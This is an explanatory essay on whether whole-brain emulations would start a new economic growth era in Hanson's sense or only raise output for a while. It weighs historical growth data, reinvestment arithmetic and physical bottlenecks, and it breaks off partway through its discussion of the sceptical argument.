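# Would whole-brain emulations change how innovation works, or only speed it up for a time?

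## What emulations are and what would count as a change of paradigm

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain that reproduces the brain's behaviour closely enough to do the same work. Nobody has built one yet. The idea comes from neuroscience and computing, but much of the interest in it is economic, because people could copy a mind that runs as software. A society that copied its best engineers and scientists might invent things far faster than any society has before.

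In his book *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes at length how an economy of emulations might work. He has also proposed a way to tell a real change in how the world innovates from an ordinary improvement. He argues that the pace of innovation has changed only a handful of times, most recently with culture, farming and industry. The question is whether emulations would bring another such change or only add minds to an otherwise unchanged process. Innovation here means both finding better ways of doing things and spreading them into use.

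### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) divide brain emulation into scanning, translation and simulation. For the scan, technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into pieces and image each piece. Workshop participants broadly agreed on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. In translation, software turns the images into a model by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, finding the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), identifying cell types and estimating how each part responds to signals. In simulation, a computer runs the model, continually updating the state of every part using the rules for how it reacts to its inputs, while a virtual or robotic body supplies sensations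 and carries out movements.

The builders of an emulation need to know how the parts of a brain behave, but not why those parts together can think. Sandberg and Bostrom treat this as one of the main attractions of the method. It also means that an emulation starts out as an ordinary human mind. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson writes that an emulation "could merely do what that brain can already do", though perhaps faster.

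Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible degrees of success in emulating a brain. At one level the emulation keeps most of the original brain's memories and skills, and at the next it can perform all the tasks of some normal human job. Arguments about innovation assume an emulation that can do such a job. They don't depend on whether it is conscious or is the same person as the original, because its inventions would work equally well either way.

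Such a mind permits three things that a biological brain does not. The first is copying. A copy is a second running instance of the same emulation, identical at the moment of copying but different afterwards as the two have different experiences. Sandberg and Bostrom note that random noise could make two instances diverge even if their experiences were the same, though each would stay within the range of behaviour expected from the original. In the 2008 essay, Hanson guesses that the first machine would cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. A firm could train a few workers intensely and then copy the best of them. The website for Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a world in which most emulations are temporary copies that end after one short task.

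The second is speed. An emulation runs as fast as its hardware allows, so subjective time, the time that the emulation experiences, can pass faster or slower than calendar time. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson gives 1,000 times human speed as typical. At that rate one calendar day holds 1,000 days of thought, or about two years and nine months. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, gives "more than three" years, which is slightly too high. Emulations could also run much slower than people. In AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson estimates that the slowest would run at somewhere between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slower than a brain if computing power is the scarce resource. They also calculate that the computers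 running one mind at normal speed must be within 300 kilometres of each other, or signals will take longer than they do in a brain. By the same reckoning, a mind at 1,000 times human speed has to fit within 300 metres.

The third is saving and restoring. An operator can store an emulation's complete state and restart it later from that point, as a backup or a fresh beginning. If an emulated researcher spends a subjective month on an approach that fails, the operator can restore the state from before that month and give the researcher a different hint.

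### Hanson's growth eras

Emulations would enormously increase the supply of skilled minds. To judge whether they would also change how innovation works, we need to know what earlier changes of that kind looked like, so Hanson turns to very long-run economic history.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took a series of estimates of world product, the market value of everything people produce, from the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody recorded world product for most of the past, but extra output then mostly fed extra people, so population can stand in for it. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer ones, based partly on genetic evidence, and added the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier stage for comparison. He saw long stretches, called growth eras, in which the quantity doubled at a roughly steady rate, separated by fairly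 quick changes to a much faster rate.

| What grew | Time to double | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings in the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | about 30 million years | – | 16 |
| Foragers (population) | about 250,000 years | 120 times | 9 |
| Farmers (population) | about 1,000 years | 250 times | 7 |
| Industry (world product) | about 15 years | 67 times | 10 by 2008 |

In Hanson's account for IEEE Spectrum, the forager population rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million over roughly two million years. That is a 400-fold increase, or between eight and nine doublings of about 230,000 years each. Dividing each era's doubling time by the next era's gives the speed-up between them. Hanson (2022), in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, rounds these speed-ups to 120, 240 and 60. He adds an infinite one at the beginning, when natural selection arose and innovation went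 from nothing to something. He also points out that each change took much less time than a single doubling in the era before, with farming taking a few millennia and industry a few centuries.

Another jump of the same order would cut today's doubling time of 15 years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. Hanson gave a range of a few weeks to a few months in 2022, but a week to a month in the 2008 essay. Starting from six years instead of fifteen gives roughly the shorter range, and six years is the doubling time his 1998 paper assigns to industry once its transition is complete. He estimates when the next change will come from the number of doublings in each era. If industry lasts about as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the change is already overdue; if it lasts as many as the brain era, the change comes around 2075. He claims little certainty for any of this. The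 abstract of Hanson (2000), the later version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, says only that the record "weakly suggests" a new and far faster era within a century.

### Meta-innovation

Hanson calls the cause of such a jump meta-innovation. It is a change in how people try new things and pass on the better versions, so that all other innovations accumulate faster.

The idea depends on the difference between a level effect and a growth-rate effect. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, an invention that doubles everyone's productivity once has a level effect. It puts the economy 15 years ahead, but the doubling time stays the same, so after 60 years the economy is 32 times its starting size instead of 16. An invention that shortens the doubling time to five years has a growth-rate effect. After 60 years the economy is about 4,000 times its starting size, and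 its lead keeps widening. Only a growth-rate effect can start an era in Hanson's sense. The two effects are hard to tell apart at first, because an economy also grows unusually fast while it is rising to a higher level.

Hanson thinks nearly all innovations have only small level effects, because improving one part of a complicated thing does little for the whole. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them makes the tractor only a little better, and each further improvement to that part helps less. An economy has more interacting parts than any tractor or firm, so its progress should be smoother still. He applies this even to advanced nanotechnology, which he thinks would only slash the cost of capital for manufacturing, a cost equal to less than 10 per cent of American output. World product grew steadily from 1950 to 2003, and he can find no single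 technology that visibly affected it.

Hanson therefore tests a proposed meta-innovation by whether growth sped up when it arrived. On his reading, the growth rate did not change when sex, language, writing or electronic computing arrived, so all four fail the test, even though they look like excellent candidates. Hanson's *The Growth Groove Game* works through the case of writing. The earliest known writing is much younger than farming, so it cannot have caused farming. Anyone who credits writing with causing industry has to explain why it did so little for several thousand years before 1800 and so much afterwards.

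This is a severe test, and a technology could fail it and still have been necessary for the next jump. Hanson allows that writing and the rest were probably important enabling factors, and that the final step in each jump may have had to wait for several of them. But he has a fair point that people easily talk themselves into expecting explosions. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* observes that an economy contains millions of possible feedback loops (denser cities produce more ideas, some of which are ideas for denser cities) and that only about five have ever changed the growth rate on this scale. Being able to describe a loop is therefore very weak evidence that it will be the next to do so.

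In the 2022 post, Hanson suggests that the four that did were all better ways to spread innovations, rather than to create them. Natural selection spreads them through reproduction. Culture began when our ancestors learned to copy what they saw others do well. He thinks farming made people settled and numerous enough to join scattered groups into one network of travel, trade and conquest. His guess for industry is European science, with its long-distance networks of experts who shared techniques. This emphasis on spreading is why Hanson later doubted whether emulations fit the pattern.

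A reader's comment under the post disputes that emphasis. In natural selection, copying introduces small changes and selection then acts on them, so the same process creates new designs and spreads them. The same is true when people copy each other's habits. This is a good objection, and it applies to the two oldest jumps, which Hanson believes he understands best. If it is right, nobody can say that spreading rather than creation caused those jumps.

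### How far to trust the yardstick

The evidence is thin. Hanson's series contains only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, and the genetic study behind them concluded only that it could not reject steady exponential growth. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed the available data on growth before modern times and judged most of it extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, the estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC in Michael Kremer's 1993 paper go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. De Long used the same population estimates as Kremer, so Hanson's figures for the farming era have the same problem. Paul Christiano, in a reply to Garfinkel, disagrees with much of his argument but agrees that the data are unreliable. He says that a 50% error in the estimate for AD 1 is enough to change the picture of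 growth before and after that date, and that the real error could easily be larger.

There is also a rival way to read the same history, in which there are no eras at all. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits one smoothly accelerating curve to world product since 10,000 BC. The core of his model is

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *y* is the size of the world economy and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, the growth rate never changes and the economy doubles at regular intervals. If *B* is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. Roodman's estimate of *B* is 0.55, which means that each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by a little under half and the next doubling takes about a third less time. Random shocks, such as epidemics, push the economy off the curve for a while. The reasoning behind the equation,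 in Roodman's plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, is that a larger economy has more capacity to innovate. On his graph the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle undulations".

Each doubling of output in the equation takes a third less time than the last, so output becomes infinite at a finite date. Roodman's median estimate for that date is 2047. He does not expect infinite output, which physics forbids, but takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

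Hanson reported that his three eras fit the data better than the best simple accelerating curve, with an average error of 1.7 per cent against 10 per cent. Christiano objects that the three-era model has more adjustable numbers, which nearly always makes a model fit more closely. He adds that it fits badly after 1500, where the data are best. Hanson's own results also show problems. When he simply added the eras together, he needed an extra one, with a doubling time of 58 years, that corresponds to nothing in particular. When he let the eras blend into each other, the change to industry was much more gradual than the change from foraging to farming, and the new way of growing did not overtake the old until 2020.

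Roodman's model also has a problem fitting the data. When he fitted it to the figures up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as that of 1820. This counts mildly against the model but doesn't refute it. In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepts that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and he would put significant weight on the episodes being over. Garfinkel thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, still leans towards acceleration but calls the fit ambiguous.

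In Roodman's picture, growth has always sped up because a bigger economy supports more people, who have more ideas. Billions of emulated researchers would then be a very large increase in what has always driven growth, and the distinction between "a new era" and "only more of the minds we already had" would lose most of its meaning. The distinction is sharp only if Hanson is right that history comes in steps.

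Some recent work questions whether growth has been steady even within the industrial era. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages as in standard theory. He also finds that the yearly amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, reach the same view with further evidence from professional forecasts. Productivity is only one ingredient of world product, so Hanson's 15-year figure could still be right. But if yearly productivity gains stepped up three times over nearly three centuries, the industrial transition looks less like the single jump he describes.

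In *The Growth Groove Game*, Hanson says "we just don't know" what caused the changes to culture, farming and industry. In that post he credits farming to the plants and animals themselves, because a better seed, unlike a better shoe, could open up a whole new territory. In the 2022 post he credits it to the trading network instead. The cause of the cultural jump, which he thinks is fairly clear, is also open to dispute. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, an essay on human evolution, points out that animals had many ways of passing on what they learned, including imitation, long before humans did, so a new ability to copy others may not have been the decisive change. A commenter there adds that farming began independently in six places. One key invention is unlikely to have appeared six times by luck, so a condition that all six places had come to share, perhaps of climate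 or population, seems a likelier cause.

The sizes of the jumps are the most certain part of this account, because errors of a factor of two or three in the figures could not explain the difference between doubling in a thousand years and doubling in fifteen. It is much less certain that growth was steady between the jumps, and the claim that each jump came from a better way to spread innovations is a conjecture about four cases.

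### Three meanings of "temporary"

The claim that emulations would speed up innovation only for a time can mean any of three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

People who call the speed-up temporary can mean that invention would surge while emulations worked through the problems that had waited for lack of researchers, and that growth would then fall back to its old rate from a higher base. Economists call this a level effect. It is the only sense of "temporary" that contradicts the claim that emulations would bring in a new growth era.

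The words "for a time" can mean that the era is short by the calendar. Hanson expects an emulation era to last only a year or two. But an economy that doubles every month doubles 12 times in one year and 24 times in two, at least as many doublings as in the foraging or farming era, and 12 doublings multiply an economy by about 4,000. The era would also not feel short to an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, which would live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.

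"For a time" can also mean that other minds soon displace emulations, most likely artificial ones not modelled on any particular brain. How soon depends on how much else happens first. Hanson argues in *Researcher Returns Diminish* for "a long age of em" because about half of the growth in such an economy could come from simply making more emulations. The economy would then double twice for each doubling that innovation alone provides, and would double perhaps twenty times before other kinds of software caught up. Displacement need not slow growth, since the successors could match or exceed the pace that emulations had set.

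## The view that emulations would begin a new era of growth

Hanson has argued since 1994 that emulations would start a new growth era. His argument depends more on how quickly factories could make workers than on brilliant inventors. A factory can make another machine in hours or days, but raising and training another skilled worker takes about twenty years. When machines multiply faster than people, each new machine has fewer people to use it and adds less to output. Emulation would remove that limit because a trained worker would consist of a computer and a file, and factories can make computers.

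### From one worker to many

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) describes an imagined contract lawyer who is an emulation, which Hanson then called an "upload". Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start without her possessions or job but with all her legal training, so she could begin work at once. If the copy's wages would cover her living costs and the repayments on her computer, a lender has reason to advance the money and the original lawyer has reason to agree. The same is true of each further copy, so copying continues until contract lawyers' pay falls to about the lowest wage that any one capable emulation will accept. Hanson concluded that the number of emulations could grow as fast as factories could build brains and bodies for them, if somebody lent the money.

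He also thought that emulations could multiply only as fast as the economy could absorb them, which would slow this down. People learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues, and at first most colleagues would be human and most machinery would run at a pace that suits humans.

The argument matters for the whole economy because labour is such a large part of it. In his IEEE Spectrum essay, Hanson notes that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and that much of the rest pays for labour indirectly. He calls human time and attention "the one permanent shortage in our entire economy".

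Hanson argues that machines have taken over human work for centuries without causing explosive growth because most tasks in an economy complement each other. When a machine does one task cheaply, the others become more valuable. Factories of the 1920s assembled cars largely by machine, which raised the pay of the people who designed the cars. The tasks that still needed people then held back the rest. Unlike an assembly line, an emulation can do nearly any mental job that a person can. Once emulations are cheaper than people, they can take over a huge range of jobs at nearly the same time, leaving few tasks that only a slow-growing human population can do.

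### The arithmetic of reinvestment

Suppose that a computer, with its share of a building and a power supply, costs $60,000, and that the emulated worker running on it earns $10,000 a week after running costs. The unit earns back its price in six weeks. If the owner has 100 units and spends all the earnings on more of them, the first week pays for about 17 and the second for nearly 20. There are 185 units after four weeks and 216 after five. An owner who reinvests the money as it arrives, without waiting for the end of each week, doubles the stock in 4.2 weeks. The general rule is

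doubling time = 0.69 × payback time

so a payback time of a year would give a doubling time of a little over eight months.

If each new unit takes six weeks to build and install after the owner pays for it, the doubling time rises from four weeks to about seven. If owners spend half their earnings on other things, it rises to about eight.

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argues that an economy can grow in two modes. In the familiar slow mode, people's preference for having things sooner limits the rate of return. In the fast mode, returns are so high that only the world's total wealth limits how much people invest. An investment that pays for itself in six weeks would plausibly put the economy in the fast mode, so the idea that people would reinvest everything may be less far-fetched than it seems.

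The economy in the example grows by adding more of the same computers and workers, without any invention. Hanson accepts that this would be largely true of an emulation economy. In *The Age of Em*, he expects innovation to matter less there than it does now, because more of the growth would come from adding inputs.

On his account, innovation would still speed up, because most small improvements come from the people who build and use a thing, and comparatively few come from research labs. So the more people use something, the faster it improves. If the number of computers in use doubled every month, their users would find in months the improvements that now take years.

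Holden Karnofsky gives new ideas a larger role. In *The Duplicator* (2021), he imagines a machine that instantly copies people. The copies produce goods and also have ideas, the ideas raise everyone's output, and the extra output pays for more copies. He argues that the economy could then double every year or month until it hit physical limits. Growth in his version keeps accelerating, whereas Hanson expects a new steady rate. In the example above, if each doubling of the stock brought enough new ideas to cut the payback time by a tenth, the doublings would take 4.2 weeks, then 3.7, then 3.4. Infinitely many of them would fit into 42 weeks, so a physical limit would have to stop the process within the year.

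In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky applies the argument to emulations, which he calls digital people. He took much of it from Hanson's book, but he finds the book too specific in many places and doesn't expect a real world of digital people to look much like the one it describes. The case for fast growth depends only on copying emulations, so it could hold even if Hanson is wrong about their cities or families.

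### Why the growth would last

The example makes the strong assumption that the millionth worker earns as much as the first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticizes this assumption in recent models of explosive growth from AI. In these models, growth continues forever if doubling all the machines and artificial workers exactly doubles output, but it eventually fades if output rises by even slightly less.

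How soon it fades depends on how strongly returns diminish. If each doubling of the stock raises output by 93 per cent instead of 100, the payback time lengthens from six weeks to about eight and a half after ten doublings. The economy is still extremely fast at that point, and no human growth era in Hanson's series lasted longer than ten doublings. If each doubling raises output by only 70 per cent, the payback time after ten doublings is about thirty weeks and still rising.

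The second figure comes from Hanson's own growth model. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced the model as covering both emulations and artificial minds, since it requires only that machines can replace workers. He developed it in the paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Leaving out a small term for human population growth, the central result is

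growth rate = (*a* + *c* × *p*) / (1 − *k* − *c*)

Here *a* is the yearly improvement in general technology, *p* is the rate at which computers get cheaper, and *k* and *c* are the weights of ordinary capital and of computers in production. Hanson sets *a* at 1 per cent, has computer prices halve every two years (which makes *p* about 35 per cent) and sets *k* at 0.5. At first *c* is 0.02, and the economy grows by a familiar 4.3 per cent a year, doubling every 16 years. When computers can do everything that workers do, they take over labour's weight of 0.25, so *c* rises to 0.27. Growth jumps to 45 per cent a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months. If people keep a fifth of labour's weight, perhaps because customers like being served by humans, the doubling time is 27 months.

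But if computers take over all the work and then stop getting cheaper, *p* is zero and the formula gives 0.01 divided by 0.23, or 4.3 per cent, the same rate as before the change. Copying workers would still produce a surge while the economy filled up with them, but in this model the surge raises the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate. The lasting increase in growth comes from better and cheaper computers, which now make up the workforce. Hanson's figures for IEEE Spectrum also rely on cheaper computing. He credits the quick production of workers with doubling or quadrupling the growth rate, and the falling cost of computing with the rest of the speed-up. That cost should fall faster still as more people use and study computers.

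This makes innovation more important to the argument than the reinvestment example suggests. An emulation economy needs steady improvements in hardware, or in something equally central, to keep growing as fast. It may not get them if ideas become harder to find.

Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. When machines took over less than 4 per cent of labour's weight, the economy's doubling time fell from 16 years to 13 months. With very slightly more, growth accelerated without end. He rightly set this version aside to keep his estimates conservative. It shows that learning from experience could matter a great deal, but it can't be used to estimate how much, because the results change so drastically when one number moves from 0.25 to 0.24.

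### What speed and saved teams add

The speed of emulations contributes little to these growth rates. *The Age of Em* calls it a myth that fast minds mean fast growth. The cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so one worker at 1,000 times human speed needs about as much hardware as 1,000 workers at human speed and provides the same number of hours of thought.

Speed matters when one mind has to do the work in sequence. Suppose a proof needs thirty years of uninterrupted work by one mathematician, because each step depends on the last and someone has to understand the whole. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed could finish it in eleven days, which a thousand ordinary mathematicians working together could not. Hanson expects something similar in software, where a very fast individual or small team might spend a subjective lifetime building a single system.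 At 1,000 times human speed, fifty subjective years take 18 calendar days. He also expects minds to become inflexible after a few subjective centuries, so a longer project would have to pass to a younger mind.

Speed also makes large projects easier to organise. Karnofsky borrows Hanson's idea that managers could speed up any team that fell behind, so that every part of a project was ready on time. They could then attempt plans that are now too risky because one late part would ruin them.

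Saved copies would let operators reproduce a trained team, which more hardware alone can't do. Hanson suggested in 1994 that people who work well together might be copied as a group, forming "team families". Suppose five engineers spend five subjective years learning to design a new kind of engine. If an operator saves the team and starts 1,000 copies of it, the training comes to less than two days per copy. Today much of what such a team knows spreads only when its members change jobs or train other people, which takes years. An emulated team could start work wherever there was hardware to run it.

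The best reason to think that emulations would change the process of innovation as well as its scale is that better methods would spread much faster if teams could be saved and copied. This advantage wears off because a saved team knows nothing about what happened after it was saved, and its knowledge would go out of date quickly in a fast-growing economy.

Karnofsky adds that an emulation could make hundreds of copies of itself to try different ways of solving a problem or learning a skill, then keep the most successful one and copy it. *The Age of Em* similarly argues that employers would want trainees to turn out very differently, because they need to keep only the best, but would want finished workers to be reliably alike.

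### Hanson's figures

Hanson's forecasts for the doubling time range from a week to more than two years. The shortest ones do not come from his growth model.

| Method | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Growth model, with computer prices halving every two years | 18 months, or 27 if some jobs stay human |
| Growth model, with larger weights for capital and labour | under 6 months |
| Time for a 3D printer to make another 3D printer | 1 to 5 weeks |
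| A jump as large as the jumps to farming and industry | 1 week to 1 month |
| Figure he adopts for the rest of *The Age of Em* | 1 month |

Hanson concludes from the example of 3D printers that present manufacturing could copy itself in a few weeks to a few months. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own components in three days. If another machine made the other half equally fast, a printer could reproduce itself in about a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it would take five weeks. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, quotes this reasoning in a critical review of the book for Econlib (2016).

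The printer estimate at least addresses how fast equipment can reproduce, which is the relevant mechanism. It is still weak, because it relies on a guess about how long it takes to make the half of a printer that a printer can't print, which presumably includes the motors and electronics. It also leaves out the mines, chemical works and power stations that supply the printer. Emulations run on computer chips, and a chip plant takes years to build.

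The other way to arrive at a doubling time of one month is to extrapolate from past jumps in growth, as Hanson also does in Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015). *The Age of Em* calls this only a weak clue, and his own uses of it give widely varying results. His growth paper cites a projection from history that the economy would most likely move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025. That year has passed without any such change. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* puts the change about 150 years after 1998, and the essay for IEEE Spectrum puts it around 2075 on one reading of the eras. A method that gives such different dates, and doubling times that differ by a factor of ten or more, can't support a figure as exact as one month.

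### Experiments, construction and materials

The main objection to all these forecasts is that thinking is only one part of innovation. Researchers also wait for cells to grow, for patients to recover and for prototypes to wear out, and thinking faster doesn't shorten these waits. Suppose a ten-year project consists of five years of thinking and five years of waiting. At 1,000 times human speed, the thinking takes less than two days, but the waiting still takes five years, so the project goes only about twice as fast. If waiting makes up a tenth of the project, it can go at most ten times as fast.

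Emulations could ease this limit. They could think much harder about each experiment before running it and run many at the same time, so a project would need fewer rounds. An operator could also pause or slow an emulated researcher while an experiment ran, so the delay would waste little computing time. These methods would help less in medicine than in mathematics or software, where researchers have little to wait for.

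The same difficulty applies to growth as a whole. The economists Aghion and Jones suggest, in a paper on artificial intelligence, that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". If thought becomes cheap while steel, energy or building land remains scarce, thought becomes a smaller share of the economy's costs and the scarce input a larger one. For example, an economy that runs on solar panels can't keep growing faster than its panels can generate the energy needed to make more of them, however many engineers it has.

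Caplan objects that hundreds of bottlenecks would hold back growth, including zoning rules, other regulations, natural resources and any crucial task that emulations did badly and slow humans had to do instead. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the yearly growth rate of the world economy. He also thinks that a claim as fantastic as the economy doubling every month starts with a probability near zero, and that Hanson's arguments are much too flimsy to raise it.

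Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have used the same reasoning to rule out farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, and people eventually overcame them. He grants that regulation and other obstacles may delay an emulation economy, but his forecast is about what happens after somebody removes them. The first city or nation to remove them might quickly dominate the world, so each has a strong reason to try.

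This is a good answer to the part of the objection about laws and habits, because zoning can't hold back the whole world for long if one place abolishes it and grows a hundred times faster than its neighbours. It is a poor answer to the part about physics and chemistry, since competition can't make concrete set in an hour. The historical comparison also doesn't show how fast an emulation economy would grow. Industry overcame the obstacles of the farming era, but the resulting economy still took 15 years to double.

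One commenter under another Econlib post (2016) defends monthly doubling by arguing that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and a place connected to a network, so those are all the economy has to double. Karnofsky similarly argues that it hardly matters if emulations lack human bodies. They might be poor at some physical jobs, but they could probably do everything needed to make more computers, which would mean more emulations. These arguments leave fewer bottlenecks, but making computers still requires mines, factories and power stations.

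Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. If they are right, emulations that worked only in laboratories might not start a new era of growth, and the case for one depends on emulations also running mines and factories, presumably through robots.

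Recent estimates of how fast such an economy could grow are slower than Hanson's doubling every month but much faster than Caplan allows. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could double with present methods of production. It finds that doubling would take about a year, even after allowing for construction delays and resource depletion, or about two years if people save only a moderate share of output. *The Industrial Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, also arrives at about a year for robot factories using current physical technology. It expects physical growth to start later and be slower than growth in thinking. Both works are about artificial intelligence, but the calculation would be much the same for emulated workers with robot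 bodies.

An economy that doubled every year would be growing about 15 times as fast as today's. That is a smaller jump than the ones that came with farming and industry, but if the faster growth lasted, it would still be a growth-rate effect. The physical bottlenecks therefore weaken Hanson's forecast, but they don't refute the view that emulations would begin a new era of growth.

Monthly doubling would need production methods that don't exist yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, argued in the same Econlib comments that Caplan can reject even yearly doubling only by assuming that molecular nanotechnology, or building things molecule by molecule, is impossible. Forethought expects tiny machines that could eventually copy themselves in days or weeks, but it bases this on how costs have fallen in other industries and on comparisons with living things that reproduce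 that fast. Emulated engineers might well invent such machines. The forecast of monthly doubling would then depend on a major innovation, in an economy where Hanson expects innovation to matter less than it does now.

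## The view that emulations would only multiply the minds we already have

A sceptic can accept that factories would turn out emulated workers very fast and still object that the workers would be the same people as before. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes and comments on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, contains a comparison that helps explain the objection. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked store nearby, people who slowly got better at picking locks would one day gain all of it at once, but they wouldn't learn how to design the next device. Emulating a brain would be a similar theft from nature. People who copied brains might have as many human minds as they could afford to run, but no better idea of how to make a different one.

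### The argument in premises

1. A change of paradigm needs a new way to create or spread innovations.
2. An emulation has the capacities of the person scanned.
3. Copying it adds more minds of the same kind.
4. Little useful variation (changes that produce something new) or recombination (the joining of improvements that arose separately) can take place inside an emulated brain.
5. So emulations would quicken the existing process of innovation until its returns ran down.

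No single author seems to argue the whole of this. The steps come from several people, some of whom reject the conclusion.

The first premise comes from Hanson's account of meta-innovation. He also supports the second in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, where he compares emulating a brain to making a new computer behave like an old one, so that the old software runs as it always did. The third premise seems to follow from the second. The physicist David Deutsch makes a much stronger claim, that all thinking minds are of one kind.

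The fourth has an early supporter in *Re: Uploading*, an archived mailing-list exchange in which one participant thinks that a billionfold increase in speed, together with immortality, is about all that anyone could get from uploading. Designing something better would require understanding how intelligence works, which could be enormously difficult. This comes closest to the full argument, but the same participant immediately weakens it by adding that uploads might need 100,000 years of vigorous research to understand intelligence, which would take about an hour at a billion times human speed.

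The conclusion has support from people who think extra scientists already add little to science. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He concludes that, to a first approximation, adding scientists now accomplishes nothing.

### Hanson's doubt of October 2022

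Hanson himself moved some way towards this view in October 2022. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, he attributes the four past jumps to better ways of spreading innovations, and reasons that if the next jump had a similar cause, it would also come from a better way of spreading them. He still thinks the scenario in *The Age of Em* is plausible. His "main doubt" is that he predicted much faster growth there mainly for a different reason, which makes the scenario "a substantial deviation from prior trends". He adds, "But maybe I'm wrong there."

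This doubt is narrower than the argument in premises. Hanson says that his forecast relies on a different kind of cause from the one he finds in history. He does not say that emulations would fail to speed up growth, or that nobody could vary or combine emulated minds. The difference in cause is a reason to be less confident in the forecast, but four past cases can't show that growth never speeds up in any other way.

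He may also have conceded too much. In the same post, he lists "direct brain state transfer" among his guesses about the next meta-innovation. Starting a copy of a trained engineer in another city comes close to that, since the copy has even the skills that nobody could write down.

But copying only spreads whole minds. Suppose the emulated staff of one factory find a better way to cast a part, and the staff of another find a better way to cool it. The owner can fill every factory with copies of either staff, but neither staff knows both methods. Somebody still has to teach one staff the other's method, as people do now. Copying is therefore a new way to spread skills to new places, but it doesn't give an existing mind a new way to learn someone else's improvement unless operators can merge what separate copies have learned.

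### Creating, spreading and coordinating

The commenter who told Hanson that natural selection and culture create new things as they spread them also proposes a third kind of breakthrough, in coordination. His examples range from cells and many-celled bodies to villages, states and scientific communities. If better coordination can also start a growth era, being able to copy whole teams is another reason to think emulations could start one.

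Farming and industry are awkward cases for Hanson's emphasis on how innovations spread. At first sight they look like new ways to produce food and energy. Hanson also explains how they spread innovations better, but he admits that these explanations are less certain than those for the older jumps.

A jump may also need no new method. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a model by Weitzman in which new ideas come from combining old ones. Twenty ideas make 190 possible pairs and forty make 780, so doubling the stock of ideas roughly quadruples the pairs. In the example given there, the number of ideas grows at a roughly steady rate for five rounds of research and explodes in the sixth. This happens because enough ideas have accumulated, without anyone finding a better way to create or spread them.

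If history worked like this, the first premise would be false. Very large numbers of ordinary minds would also be useful in this model, because somebody has to try out the combinations. A few people could test 780 pairs, but millions of ideas make trillions of pairs, and a shortage of people to test them could hold back progress. Emulations would relieve that shortage even if they were no cleverer than the people scanned. However, many explanations fit a curve that stays low for a long time and then shoots up, so the curve's resemblance to the history of income is weak evidence for this model.

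The first premise can be read in two ways. If a change of paradigm just means a meta-innovation in Hanson's sense, the premise is true by definition, and copying trained workers might qualify because it distributes skill in a new way. On the stricter reading, only better spreading can change the paradigm. That is a substantive claim about history, and a stronger argument against emulations doing so. It is also the reading the commenter disputes.

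### What follows from having the same minds

The second premise can mean that an emulation starts with the capacities of the person scanned. That is nearly true by definition, because an emulation that couldn't do the person's work would be a failed or partial one. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* mentions partial emulations, such as ones that are humanlike but don't copy any particular person, and ones that can do some human tasks but are otherwise alien.

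The premise can also mean that an emulation never acquires new capacities, and this doesn't follow. An emulation that studied for several subjective lifetimes might learn to do things the original person never could. It could also use better tools. A commenter in the reading group expects employers to want workers with traits that no human has. Such a worker could replay every conversation it had ever had, or control a machine directly instead of through simulated fingers. Another participant replies that better memories and new ways of communicating would not make people all that inhuman, since these additions seem not much more extreme than the pencil, the telephone and coffee.

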